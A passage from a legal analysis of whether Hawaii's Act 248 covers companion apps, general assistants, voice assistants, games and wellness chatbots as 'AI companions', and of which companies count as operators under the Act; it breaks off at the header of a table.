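That condition could be a problem for toys, because a parent usually sets them up. If a mother creates a profile with her daughter's name and age, the daughter "has" a profile even though she did not generate it. If the toy needs only the mother's account, the company could argue that she is the user and that the toy simulates a relationship with someone other than the user. A regulator might answer that a stored record of the girl is a profile. That is a somewhat strained reading, since "profile" appears beside "account" and may mean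 something a person registers. The wording therefore gives the company a real argument, though a court would probably want to avoid excluding the children who worried the legislature most.

A wearable companion may ask an unprompted question in response to speech it overhears. For example, a pendant that listens all day might hear its owner argue with her sister and then ask the owner whether she is all right. This question is unprompted because the owner was not speaking to the device. A pendant that only records meetings and writes summaries may store far more information about its owner, but it does not simulate a relationship.

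ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot that Intuition Robotics makes for older people, would be covered if it remembers its owner, asks about her feelings and keeps talking with her about her life. The Act has no exemption for devices that help lonely people. Asking whether she feels lonely today is an emotion-based question, while asking whether she has taken her pills is a health reminder. "How did you sleep?" could be either, depending on what the robot does with the answer. A robotic pet that purrs and moves but cannot talk is not covered, because it asks no questions and holds no dialogue.

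### Likely status of each product

The statuses below assume that the Act requires all three features.

| Product | Memory | Unprompted emotional questions | Ongoing personal dialogue | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Keeps memories and learns preferences | Sends check-ins about feelings | Follows up on earlier conversations | Covered |
| Character.AI | Remembers recent chats and facts users choose | One user reported jealous messages; varies by character | Chats can last for months | Very likely covered for friends and partners |
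| Grok's companions | Depends on what the character can recall | One user's example, after he raised his feelings | Needs evidence from later sessions | Probably covered if they remember users and regularly ask |
| My AI | An advocate says it remembers past sessions | Needs testing | Children's use is indirect evidence | Uncertain |
| Meta's AI characters | Depends on the character | Depends on the character | More likely for a friend or partner | Covered if a character has all three features |
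| AI toys | Varies by model | Varies by model | Varies by model | Uncertain if the child has no profile |
| Wearable companions | Varies by model | Comments on overheard events could count | Varies by model | Covered if built as a confidant with all three features |
| ElliQ | Must remember past conversations | Health reminders alone are not enough | Must go beyond routine reminders | Covered if it has all three features |

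## Are general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini covered?

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as currently offered, are probably not AI companions under the Act, but they come close. All three can remember users and will discuss a personal matter such as a divorce for as long as the user wants. Whether the Act covers them depends mainly on how often they ask about a user's feelings when the user hasn't raised the subject.

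Whether general assistants are covered affects far more people than whether any companion app is. Jai Jaisimha gave lawmakers a figure of 1.2 million attached users, or 0.15 percent of the total, which implies that ChatGPT had about 800 million users. The bill originally regulated conversational AI services, and there was little doubt that this included ChatGPT. *'AI psychosis' bills pass Senate, House committees* (Brestovansky, 2026) gave ChatGPT as the example of such a service. Negotiators changed the term in April, which made it hard to determine whether general assistants are covered.

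### Memory and personal conversation

ChatGPT has the memory feature. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. A newer version also keeps updating a general summary of information about the user. OpenAI says this can help people "pick up where you left off", which is close to what the Act means by facilitating ongoing engagement.

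ChatGPT users can turn memory off or open a temporary chat that adds nothing to it. As with other products, neither option changes the classification. Even with memory off, ChatGPT may use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. That use alone would not count as the memory feature, because its purpose is not personalization. People who try ChatGPT without an account are probably not "users" under the Act.

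Anthropic and Google both added memory of past chats to their assistants in 2025, so the same reasoning applies to Claude and Gemini.

The dialogue feature is less certain. ChatGPT can now connect to a user's bank accounts, credit report and health records, and discuss them month after month. These subjects are broadly personal, but talking about a credit score does little to simulate a human relationship. Conversations in which users confide in ChatGPT are better evidence. If a woman describes her failing marriage on Monday, ChatGPT can use what she said when she returns on Thursday. A court could easily find that ChatGPT has this feature too, because OpenAI built the memory that lets her resume the dialogue, though OpenAI could argue that she is the one sustaining it.

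### Messages that the assistant sends first

Until recently, a general assistant wrote only in reply to a user, but OpenAI has been changing that. Its Pulse feature prepared daily updates from a user's chats and interests. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* said that with this feature, ChatGPT was moving from answering questions to being "a proactive assistant that works on your behalf".

Pulse could ask unprompted questions. An OpenAI screenshot in C# Corner's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Pulse* shows it asking what the user prefers when traveling, with choices including family-friendly hotels and affordable options. That question would not count toward the question feature because it is about hotels, not emotions.

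OpenAI later decided to retire Pulse and direct people to scheduled tasks, which run at times the user sets. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* explains that proactive features work best when they are personalized, "action-oriented" and under the user's control. This is modest evidence against coverage because it describes an assistant that does tasks rather than one that checks on people.

A user could still schedule a general assistant to ask about her mood every night. She would have both prompted and solicited the question because she wrote it herself, unlike a Replika user who only turns on notifications.

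Dots come closer to being covered. OpenAI introduced these always-on agents in September 2026 for some paying customers aged 18 and older. A dot works toward goals between conversations, using its own cloud computer and the apps its owner has connected. Since October 28, some US subscribers have been able to exchange texts with their dots. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a dot will also send unprompted texts with updates that may be relevant. It uses the same memory in texts and in the app.

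A dot has a memory and can start conversations on the same phone screen where its owner hears from friends. A text saying that a flight is late would not give it the question feature, because the text is an update and contains no question. It would have the feature if it regularly sent texts such as "You sounded low last night, are you feeling better?"

### Warmth and published rules

An assistant can be warm without simulating a relationship, and OpenAI says this is its aim. Joanne Jang, then the company's head of model behavior, called this designing for warmth without selfhood in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*. She thought science could not yet settle whether a model is conscious, and gave priority to how conscious it seems to users because that affects their well-being. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be approachable without having a backstory or implying that it has feelings or desires,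 according to an AiNews report on the essay.

This matters because an AI companion must simulate its own side of a relationship, as Replika does with its character's diary. A chatbot that doesn't simulate a past, moods or a wish to see the user again is much less like a partner, even if it writes kindly.

Other rules have a similar aim:

- OpenAI treats emotional reliance on ChatGPT as a safety risk and trained its default GPT-5 model to discourage exclusive attachment, with clinicians helping to define what is unhealthy, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*.
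- Anthropic has called emotional dependency on Claude a negative pattern "that we want to discourage", in a passage quoted in an advocacy letter that the University of San Diego published.
- *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, lets Claude give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person's having other sources of support. It also forbids Claude to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.
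- Google says that it developed Gemini to help prevent claims of sentience, though it describes this as a protection for minors.

If "designed" refers to the developer's intention, published rules are direct evidence, but if it refers to the product's function, they matter only as far as the product follows them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behavior, and most of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists of instructions to the model. An instruction that the model often ignored would show that OpenAI had good intentions, but little about how the product functions.

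The companies also market their assistants as warm. OpenAI's help index, *ChatGPT*, lists settings for how warm and enthusiastic replies are and a choice of personalities. One of the English voices added in October 2026 is called Bubbie, a Yiddish word for grandmother. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, wrote that the company wanted ChatGPT "to feel like yours", according to Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025).

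An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that people often confuse warmth with sycophancy, and that the company can train and test the two separately. This is a sensible defense against the charge that a friendly model must also flatter its users, but it makes it hard for OpenAI to call its model's warmth an accident. Still, OpenAI has only admitted to choosing a tone, and a model can be warm without being a friend, just as a hotel receptionist can be with guests.

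### The arguments for and against coverage

A regulator would ask a court to consider all of this together. Suppose a man whose father is dying talks to ChatGPT every night. The system remembers the father's name and the date of the operation, replies in the gentle tone he chose in the settings, and sometimes asks how he is coping. To him, it is very like a friend. OpenAI cannot claim surprise, since Jang acknowledged in her essay that people confide in ChatGPT and even describe it as "alive", and guessed that such bonds would deepen. The regulator would add that the negotiators left out House Bill 1782's sentence on general-purpose tools.

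The regulator might also quote Representative Trish La Chica. After the legislature passed the bill, she objected that the AI tools children use most are often exempt from oversight, Kauai Now reported. But in Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi State Legislature passes Artificial Intelligence Disclosure And Safety Act*, she spoke of AI designed to build ongoing relationships, a narrower class. One legislator's comments after a vote are weak evidence of what the legislature meant, and these two support different readings of the act.

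OpenAI would first point to the range of functions it builds into ChatGPT. In September and October 2026, OpenAI added slide presentations, flashcards, audio transcripts, a credit-score tracker and connections to calendars, none of which is needed to simulate a friend. These functions aren't a complete defense, because a companion inside a larger product can count as its own system, as Grok's characters might. But a regulator would then have to identify the companion inside ChatGPT. The same assistant comforts a user at night and formats his spreadsheet in the morning, and OpenAI's help index describes ChatGPT's personalities as shaping the style of its responses.

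OpenAI would also argue that ChatGPT asks about the man's feelings because he brought up his father's illness. Some of its questions surely go beyond a direct response, but an occasional stray question doesn't show that OpenAI designed the system to simulate a relationship.

The argument against coverage is currently stronger. The regulator has good evidence on memory and dialogue, but these features are as useful for tutoring or accounting as for friendship, so they don't show by themselves that a company designed its assistant to simulate a relationship. The regulator's case would be stronger if the assistant regularly asked unprompted questions about feelings. That would supply the missing feature, and because such questions have few uses in an assistant built for tasks, it would also suggest that the assistant was designed to simulate a relationship.

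If a court held that any one of the three features was enough, memory alone would satisfy the list, and the assistants' makers could rely only on the design clause.

### What would change the answer

Existing tests of these models do not measure how often they ask such questions. The retention scores from Kwok and colleagues do not measure this either, because a model can also prolong a conversation by offering to draft an email. In their example about panic attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unsolicited remark about emotion, but it was advice, not a question. If the model had added, "Are you feeling calmer today?", its reply would have contained the kind of question the Act describes.

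A maker could therefore move its assistant across the line, in either direction, with quite small changes.

| Change to the assistant | Likely effect under the Act |
|---|---|
| It asks every user each evening how the day felt, by default | It gains the question feature, and the check-in is also evidence of design |
| A dot sends more updates about flights and deliveries | None, because updates are not questions about emotion |
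| A dot regularly asks whether its owner is still upset | It gains the question feature, though OpenAI could still contest the design clause |
| The maker adds a preset personality with a past and feelings for the user | Strong evidence of design for that personality, which would still need all three features |
| The maker trains the model not to ask about feelings during practical tasks | The assistant moves further outside the definition |
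| The maker removes memory across chats entirely | The assistant very likely lacks the memory feature |

Most makers would train their assistants to stop asking these questions rather than give up memory, which is more valuable to them. An assistant that never asks how a grieving user is doing may seem cold, and some people would be worse off. A maker could still keep questions about immediate danger, which probably don't count toward the question feature.

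### How many people use assistants this way

Emotional conversations are a small share of what people do with general assistants. In *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), Anthropic used automated tools to examine about 4.5 million Claude conversations. It classed 2.9 percent as emotional, a category that included coaching and relationship advice. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 percent of the conversations.

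*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to analyze more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional signals. The researchers also had close to 1,000 participants use ChatGPT for 28 days and found that very heavy use correlated with more self-reported dependence. Heavy use may produce dependence, or people already inclined to depend on the chatbot may use it more.

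OpenAI published its estimate of emotionally attached users in October 2025, along with an estimate that 0.07 percent of users showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Axios pointed out that even these small percentages amount to hundreds of thousands of people.

Surveys of young people give much higher figures, partly because they count people rather than conversations. Imua Alliance cited two in its testimony for the April 1 hearing. In one, about one in eight Americans aged 12 to 21 used AI chatbots for mental health advice. Two-thirds of those did so at least monthly, and more than 93 percent found the advice helpful. In the other, by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, 72 percent of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used AI companions, and 33 percent had used them for social interaction or relationships. That survey's use of "companion" doesn't follow the Act's definition, so its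 percentages don't show how many teenagers use products the Act covers.

None of these figures settles whether an assistant is an AI companion. A company would stress the percentages and a regulator would stress the head counts, but the Act sets no threshold for either. The studies also don't distinguish who raised an emotional topic. If a man writes to Claude about his loneliness, the classifier counts an emotional conversation whether Claude asked about it or he brought it up himself. Under the Act, that difference may determine whether Claude is an AI companion. Researchers could use the same transcripts to count the unsolicited questions that the models asked.

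People's attachment to GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, shows how the way people use a product can be confused with the way it was designed. Fans had once persuaded OpenAI to keep the model, and when the company moved to retire it again in February 2026, some began building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). A regulator could have argued that a company that keeps a model because people are attached to it has made that attachment part of its product. OpenAI could have replied that it was giving customers a tool they liked, and its later removal of the model from ChatGPT supports that account. Either way, users' attachment would not have shown that GPT-4o asked unprompted questions about how they felt.

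### Gemini's safeguards for minors

Google gave Hawaii lawmakers its assurance about Gemini and simulated human-like relationships at three hearings. It made the assurance in its February 10 statement, which the legislature published with the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026), and repeated it on March 24 and April 1. The wording resembles the Act's definition, probably by coincidence, because the negotiators took their wording largely from New York's law.

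Google said this safeguard helps keep minors from becoming emotionally dependent, but in the same list it described its suicide protocol as applying "regardless of age". The contrast suggests that the relationship safeguard may be weaker or absent for adults. It does not show that Gemini simulates relationships with adults, since a company can omit a safeguard without designing the behavior it would prevent. The testimony does show that Google thought a general assistant might start simulating relationships unless its makers worked to prevent it.

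A product could be an AI companion for adults but not for minors. The definition has no age condition, but it depends on what a "system" is designed to do, and a company may run two systems under one name. OpenAI already offers ChatGPT for Teens, predicts which accounts belong to minors, and restricts dots to adults. If an adult version asked people about their feelings every night and the teenage version had no such function, it would make sense to classify them separately, as it would to separate a romantic character from a coding assistant in the same app.

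A company would usually hurt its own position by objecting that one app is one system, because the companion features in the adult version would then bring the teenage version under the Act as well. A regulator would have a better objection if the two versions shared a model and differed only by an instruction that often failed. The teenage version would then behave much like the adult one, and it would also be a companion on the function reading.

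Children who end up in the adult version would still be protected if the versions were classified separately. A girl who registered with an adult's age, as the 12-year-old on Character.AI apparently did, would be a user of the adult version, so the operator would owe her the general protections from the start. It would also have to follow the rules for minors once it had reasonable certainty of her age.

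### Personas that users write

A user can tell a general assistant to play Maya, a girlfriend who misses him and asks about his day. ChatGPT can save that instruction and apply it to later chats. For that user, the assistant may have all three features.

A user who tells ChatGPT to act as his girlfriend, Maya, probably doesn't make it an AI companion. The design clause concerns what the system's makers built, and the user wrote this character himself. He also asked for Maya to ask him questions, so her questions are at least arguably solicited. OpenAI has a stronger defense here than Character.AI's makers, whose service exists for such characters, because ChatGPT would just as readily follow an instruction to act as a strict copy editor.

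The defense weakens as the company contributes more to the role-play, for instance by offering Maya as a preset or by training its model to play such partners more convincingly. If a user published Maya for strangers to use, the reasoning about Character.AI would apply.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to developers, so people can rebuild it outside ChatGPT. Someone who builds a copy only for himself isn't an operator, because he hasn't made it available to the public. If he released it as a companion, he could become one, and the Act would protect OpenAI as the developer of the underlying model.

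### What companies and lawyers have said

Google's requests to the legislature suggest that it expected the original bill to cover the Gemini app. On February 10 it asked the Senate committees to drop the language on systems integrated into other software, so that the bill would not cover, for example, Google Maps or the use of Gemini to summarize a document in Google Docs. It also asked them to remove guest users from the bill, saying that the duties could be met only for logged-in users. The next Senate draft included both changes. Google did not ask for an exemption for the Gemini app. In its April 1 statement, published with that of the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General, it asked the House to restore the seven deleted exemptions, but none of them would clearly have excluded the app.

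At the same hearing, the wireless trade group CTIA said that the exemptions had kept the bill focused on "AI companion systems and general-purpose conversational AI services". CTIA therefore treated companions and general assistants as separate categories and thought the bill should cover both. Three weeks later, the negotiators kept only the term for companions. Makers of general assistants therefore have a fair argument that the final text excludes their products, though CTIA was describing the bill's purpose and not proposing a definition.

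Policymakers worry about all-purpose services like ChatGPT because people often use them in companion-like ways, according to *A view from DC*, a commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It adds that definitions of companion chatbots are often broad. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) explains that a definition based on what a chatbot can do may cover general-purpose assistants even when companionship is not their main function. It classes New York's law, the model for Hawaii's wording, as based on behavior instead, which makes the law less likely to cover an assistant that could act as a companion but normally doesn't.

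Before California enacted its companion law, the law firm Crowell published *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*. The firm expected plaintiffs to argue that the law covers any chatbot that has human-like features or sustains a relationship over several interactions. It advised companies to consider limiting their chatbots' functions or documenting that the chatbots' main purpose is customer service or technical support. The maker of a general assistant can't honestly document such a narrow purpose, and in Hawaii a statement of purpose would not outweigh the product's behavior if it regularly asked users how they felt.

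## Are customer-service bots, tutors, wellness apps and voice assistants covered?

Act 248 does not cover most customer-service bots, workplace tools and tutors, because they are not designed to simulate a relationship. Voice assistants and game characters come closer to meeting the definition of an AI companion, and some wellness chatbots probably meet it.

Because the Act has no exemptions, a company has to check how its product behaves, and check again whenever an update gives the product a longer memory or a warmer manner. The seven exemptions in the Hawaii State Legislature's House Draft 1 mostly depended on what a product was for, so a company could often have read the list once to find out whether its product was exempt. The lack of exemptions does help companies in one way, since the state would have to prove that a product meets the definition, whereas a company that relies on an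 exemption normally has to prove that it fits.

### Service bots and workplace tools

CTIA said in testimony that telephone and broadband companies use chatbots to route calls and to answer questions about bills, accounts and products at any hour. Charter, the largest broadband provider in Hawaii, wanted this kind of bot exempted.

Suppose a Charter customer's internet keeps failing. The company's bot retrieves the record of his two calls last week, apologizes, and asks whether the connection is working now. It may have the memory feature, because it uses his earlier calls to tailor this one. But its question is about a router, and his account is a personal matter only in the broad sense. If the bot then asks how satisfied he was, it is asking him to rate the service. The design clause removes any remaining doubt that the bot isn't covered, since Charter would want it to solve his problem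 so that he doesn't have to call again.

A customer-service bot would very likely become an AI companion if the company had it phone older customers every week, ask whether they had been lonely, and continue last week's conversation about their grandchildren. It wouldn't matter which department ran the bot. Even the deleted exemption might not have covered it, since the company would not be using it "solely" for customer service.

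Workplace tools fall outside the definition for similar reasons. An assistant that drafts documents or code may remember someone's projects and preferred style for years, but it asks about the work. An employer could build a more personal bot that asks employees every Friday how burned out they feel and follows up on their answers the next week. If only its own staff can use the bot, the employer has not made it available to the public and so is not an operator, even though the exemption for internal tools was deleted.

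### Tutors and language apps

CCIA listed AI tutors and language apps among the products that the April version of the bill might cover by accident. A math tutor clearly falls outside the final definition. It remembers which fractions a student gets wrong, but its conversation is about math. "Nice work, keep going" is encouragement, not a question. If the tutor asks "Is this getting frustrating?" after a third wrong answer, it is at least arguably responding to what the student typed.

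Language apps are harder to classify because language practice often involves personal questions, such as how a student feels today, who is in her family and what she did over the weekend. If an app such as Duolingo asked these questions through a chatbot that remembered her answers, it could have all three features on a literal reading, and only the design clause would keep it outside the Act. The maker would have a good argument under that clause, because the app asks how she feels so that she will practice a verb, and an invented answer works as well as a true one.

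The maker would lose that argument if it made the practice partner a friend with a life of its own, who followed up on the learner's real troubles and said it had missed her. A reminder that the app's mascot is sad about a skipped lesson doesn't go nearly that far, and it contains no question.

The state's Department of Education seems to have distinguished teaching software from companions. It told the April 1 hearing that it strongly supports laws to keep students under 18 from using "relational chatbots", and it also mentioned the technology it is bringing into its classrooms.

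### Voice assistants

Alexa+, the conversational version of Amazon's voice assistant, is a closer case. Amazon says that using it feels "more like engaging with an insightful friend" than interacting with technology. According to Amazon's help page *Conversations with Alexa+*, Alexa carries context between devices, learns from corrections and asks questions to get to know its users. It very likely has the memory feature.

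Whether Alexa+ is covered depends on the questions it asks. Amazon says these help it suggest recipes that suit a user's diet and give updates on favorite teams. It also remembers whether someone who asks for "Hello" means the song by Adele or the one by Lionel Richie. A question about food may be unprompted, but it isn't about emotion. On this evidence, Alexa+ is probably not an AI companion, despite Amazon's comparison to a friend.

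Alexa's personality settings could complicate that answer. Amazon offers styles called Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy, and says they change Alexa's tone but not its capabilities. *Amazon Introduced Three New, Distinct Alexa+ Personality Styles* (McQuarrie, 2026) lists emotional openness as one of five measures behind the styles. The question feature concerns what a system does, so two styles with identical capabilities could differ under the Act. If Sweet regularly asked a tired-sounding user what was weighing on him, and Brief never did, a regulator would have a much stronger case against Sweet.

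A smart speaker can also start a conversation without anyone opening an app. If Amazon had Alexa ask "How are you feeling tonight?" at dinnertime by default and then discuss the answer, Alexa would have the missing feature, and there would be some evidence of design. Amazon can avoid this by limiting Alexa's questions to preferences and tasks.

Removing the exemptions mattered for voice assistants. House Draft 1 exempted any "voice-activated virtual assistant for a consumer electronic device", however intimate its conversation. A company could have put a romantic companion in a smart speaker and argued that the bill did not apply. The exemption in the Hawaii State Legislature's *HB1782 SD1* (2026) was narrower, covering only voice assistants "limited to executing commands", which does not describe Alexa+.

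### Game characters

The Entertainment Software Association asked lawmakers to make clear that the bill did not cover chatbots in video games. It described them as characters in a story, "not standalone AI companions designed to simulate personal relationships". Four weeks later, the negotiators adopted a similar distinction, except that the Act does not require a companion to be standalone.

Most game characters are outside the definition because their conversations are not about the player. If a knight in a fantasy game asks the player's character whether she still grieves for her brother, the dialogue does not concern "matters personal to the user", because the brother and the grief are fictional. The relationship is also between two characters, even if the player becomes fond of the knight. And if a writer scripted all the knight's lines in advance, the game may not be using artificial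 intelligence in the Act's sense.

A knight in a game would count as an AI companion if a language model wrote his lines and he regularly asked the player about her day at school, remembered what she said and brought it up the next evening. A dating game could easily work this way. Its maker could keep it outside the Act by having the characters talk only about the plot.

Coverage could be expensive for a game company. Games often give out prizes at random, and an operator may not give a known minor points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement with the companion. A random treasure chest would probably be allowed because it encourages people to play the game in general, but a rare gift that the knight gives at random to players who keep talking to him would not be safe.

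The association also argued that age ratings and parental controls already give parents the information they need. A legislature might exempt games for that reason, but the argument doesn't affect whether a character meets the definition.

### Wellness apps

Wellness chatbots are the hardest case, because remembering people, asking how they feel and talking about their lives is often what makes these apps useful. The meditation app Headspace, for example, has a chatbot called Ebb. Headspace's product page, *Meet Ebb*, introduces it as "your mind's new best friend" and an "empathetic AI companion". The page also says Ebb is a tool, is only for adults, and is not a substitute for human care.

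Ebb has the memory feature. Headspace's own study, *Real-World Use of a Mental Health AI Companion* (2026), reports that the version introduced in July 2025 remembers all of a member's previous conversations and what they recently played in the app. Of the members who used that version, 50.8 percent completed two sessions within seven days, compared with 28.5 percent for the earlier version in the study's abstract and 25.8 percent in its main text. Headspace changed the prompts, recommendations and safety system at the same time, and offered Ebb to more members, so the comparison can't show that memory brought people back.

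Ebb also has the dialogue feature, since members talk to it about their relationships, their jobs and their trouble sleeping.

Ebb's questions are more open to argument. Ebb uses motivational interviewing, a counseling technique that relies heavily on open questions. Headspace could argue that people who open Ebb to reflect on their feelings have asked for such questions, as they would have by requesting a journaling exercise. But Headspace said in December 2025, when announcing new features, that Ebb recalls past conversations "for more thoughtful check ins about big moments or tough weeks". If a woman asks for help falling asleep and Ebb asks how she has felt since last week's argument with her sister, her request did not call for that question.

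The design clause is Headspace's best defense. The company says its safety system checks for parasocial relationships, which are one-sided bonds with a character or celebrity. Members in its study were reluctant to treat Ebb as human, and one called it "more of a guide". Unlike Replika, Ebb isn't marketed as a character with moods or a diary. But Headspace advertises a best friend, and it still called Ebb an "AI mental health companion" in its App Store listing in August 2026, after the Act took effect. A guide who knows someone's history and checks on her after a bad week also has a human relationship with her, even if it isn't a friendship.

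Ebb is therefore probably an AI companion, though less clearly than Replika. Dropping the word "companion" would not change that by itself. Headspace could take Ebb outside the definition by giving it no memory of past conversations, or by limiting it to recommending meditations and answering members' questions.

The evidence for a smaller app, Onsen, is stronger on the features and weaker on design. Its maker advertises "a conversation that remembers", and the app sends notifications through the day, including evening messages and "gentle follow-ups on things you've mentioned". A follow-up that asked how a user felt about a fight with her brother would be a clear example of the question feature. But Onsen also offers a journal, mood trackers and artwork made from the user's entries, so its maker could argue that it designed a diary that responds. The maker's statement that Onsen is "not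 a chatbot" would not help, because the definition doesn't mention chatbots.

Offering emotional support is not enough to make an app a companion under Act 248. The Act's definition does not mention "emotional support", which was in the companion definition in the Hawaii State Legislature's *HB1782 HD3* (2026). An app that plays a breathing exercise and adds a few kind sentences does not meet the Act's definition.

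An app's risk rating does not determine whether it is an AI companion. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) rated the risk to teenagers as minimal for Sonar, low for Alongside and unacceptable for Wysa, and concluded that the better products made more use of people and professional care. It is easier to argue that an app is not itself simulating a relationship if it soon passes a teenager to a human counselor.

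### What the rule on professional care implies

Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) found that developers deliberately describe chatbots as wellness, lifestyle or "companionship" products so that regulators will not classify them as medical devices. But in Hawaii, the label "companion" is evidence that the Act applies. A company that wants to avoid both kinds of regulation would do better to describe and design its product as a tool.

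The Act forbids operators from causing or programming a companion to make any statement indicating that it is "designed to provide professional mental or behavioral health care". This rule applies only to products that meet the definition of a companion, so Headspace's statement that Ebb is "not an AI therapist" helps it follow the rule but does not help show that Ebb falls outside the definition. If anything, the rule suggests that legislators expected some companions to sound like therapists.

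Before passing the bill, the legislature removed the rule's intent requirement and the word "explicitly", which had limited the rule in House Draft 1 to open claims of professional care. A companion that told a user, "Let's continue your treatment for depression", could break the rule without calling itself a therapist.

However, the rule covers what the companion says, not everything its maker says. In July 2025, Slingshot AI's press release *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* (2025) announced a free app. A companion could not easily make the headline's claim in chat, but in a press release the claim is probably outside this rule. Hawaii's general law on deceptive practices could still apply if the claim were misleading. By June 2026, Slingshot's store listing, copied in AppFollow's *Ash*, described an AI for "mental health and emotional support", which is safer wording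 for Ash to repeat to users. That description does little to settle whether Ash is a companion, which depends on whether it remembers people, asks about their feelings and simulates a relationship with them.

The rule has no exception for products that actually provide professional care. The FDA, the federal agency that regulates medical devices, has described a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats major depression and mimics "a conversation with a human therapist". If such a device also remembered its patients and asked unprompted questions about their emotions, a court might find that it was an AI companion. Its operator would then have to stop it from telling patients that it treats depression, even though a doctor had prescribed it for that purpose.

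So far, few products raise this problem. The FDA has authorized more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. Limbic's Unpacked, which is on the US market under an FDA pilot program, may test the rule. The agency has accepted that Unpacked is a medical device but has not yet authorized it, according to *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, an article by the consultancy Innolitics.

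A court could avoid the odd result by distinguishing a simulated conversation from a simulated relationship. A device that takes a patient through twelve sessions of exercises and then ends treatment may sound like a therapist without being designed to keep up a relationship. This reading would be sensible for a structured program but much less convincing for an app that anyone can confide in every night for years.

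### Were the exemptions necessary?

Industry groups had good reason to worry when they wrote to the House committee in April, because the bill then covered even billing bots. CTIA warned that companies would face requirements meant for "an entirely different category of AI". But at the same hearing, one citizen, William Caron, praised the House for removing the exemptions, which he called a loophole that "bad actors" could have used.

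The final definition addresses most of CTIA's complaint. It covers only simulated relationships, so the law does not need a clause to exclude billing bots, document editors or math tutors. In a statement published by Hawai'i House Democrats, Representative La Chica praised the bill's lack of "broad carveouts", but that doesn't mean she wanted it to cover such products.

Caron was also right that the exemptions could have applied to real AI companions. The voice-assistant clause would have exempted a girlfriend character on a smart speaker. The clause for features within other software could have exempted a knight character that asks about school, and the maker of a wellness app might have argued that stress was "a narrow and discrete topic".

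The industry's argument is stronger for products near the edge of the definition. The maker of a language app or a voice assistant can't be sure from reading the Act whether its product is covered, because coverage depends on how often the product asks about feelings and why. A cautious company might remove memory features or a kind tone that users value. Aloha Independent Living Hawaii raised a related concern when it asked that the bill's safety rules not accidentally block mental health support.

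The old exemptions would not have given these companies much certainty, though. Lawyers could have argued over whether a bot that chats about the weather is still "solely" for customer service. For wellness apps, being covered may also be less of a burden than the uncertainty. Headspace already has a system that detects suicidal thoughts and directs members to more care, and it tells them that Ebb is an AI. If the Act applies to Ebb, Headspace would probably mainly need to file an annual report and check that its methods for measuring risk are evidence-based.

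## Which companies must comply, and who settles disputed cases?

Several companies may contribute to one AI companion, but the final text of Act 248, the Hawaii Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), places duties only on an operator, a person who "develops and makes available an AI companion to the public". The other companies may have no duties under the Act even when the product plainly meets the definition. If a company disputes that it is an operator or that its product is an AI companion, a court will have to decide, because the Act creates no register of companions and no procedure for clearing a product in advance.

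### Developers and distributors

House Draft 3, the last version before the conference, covered anyone who "develops or makes available" a chatbot service, so a company that only distributed someone else's chatbot would have been an operator. The Act covers only those who do both. The Hawaii Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26* (2026) does not list this change separately, though the negotiators may have counted it among the "technical, nonsubstantive amendments" in their last item.

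A regulator might argue that negotiators who thought the change was technical didn't mean to exempt anyone from the law, and that section 1-18 lets a court read "and" as "or". But that reading would restore the "or" that the negotiators had just replaced.

The Act does not define "develops". Its clause on model developers refers to a system that a third party develops, which implies that a company can develop a companion without training its own model. Writing the character, connecting a memory and deciding when the system sends messages should count as developing a companion, but just choosing a logo and a price should not.

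The sale of Character.AI could test this. A bipartisan group of states has asked for protections for children in any sale of the bankrupt company's business, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *AG Brown seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. A buyer could argue that it had acquired a finished service and developed nothing, but that defense would fail once the buyer changed how the characters remember people or when they send messages, because it would then be developing the companion.

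The phrase "to the public" excludes fewer products than it may seem to. A companion that any adult can subscribe to is available to the public, even if the subscription is expensive, but a prototype that twenty invited testers try at home is not. A companion that a care home builds for its own residents is harder to classify, because the residents are a closed group but almost anyone of the right age could join it. The Act doesn't require the operator to be in Hawaii.

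House Draft 3 needed its exception for an app store or search engine that "merely provides access", because an app store makes apps available. Under the Act, a store that develops nothing would not be an operator even without the exception. The change to "and" matters more for sellers the exception does not cover, such as a shop that sells talking toys. The shop might have been an operator under House Draft 3, but under the Act only a company that also developed the toy can be one. Google could list other companies' companions in its store without becoming an operator, but it would be the operator of any companion it built and released itself.

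The model-developer provision covers only systems that "a third party" developed, so it doesn't protect OpenAI if ChatGPT itself is a companion. Its protection is also less certain for a model developer that helps a customer design a companion's personality, because the finished system is then partly the developer's own work. The provision limits liability only under this section of the law, so a family could still sue a model developer on other grounds.

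### One companion and four companies

Suppose company A rents out a general-purpose language model. Company B uses it to build a chatbot friend that remembers its users, asks how they feel and talks with them about their lives. Company C sells the chatbot under its own name, and an app store lists it.

| Company | Under House Draft 3's "or" | Under the Act's "and" |
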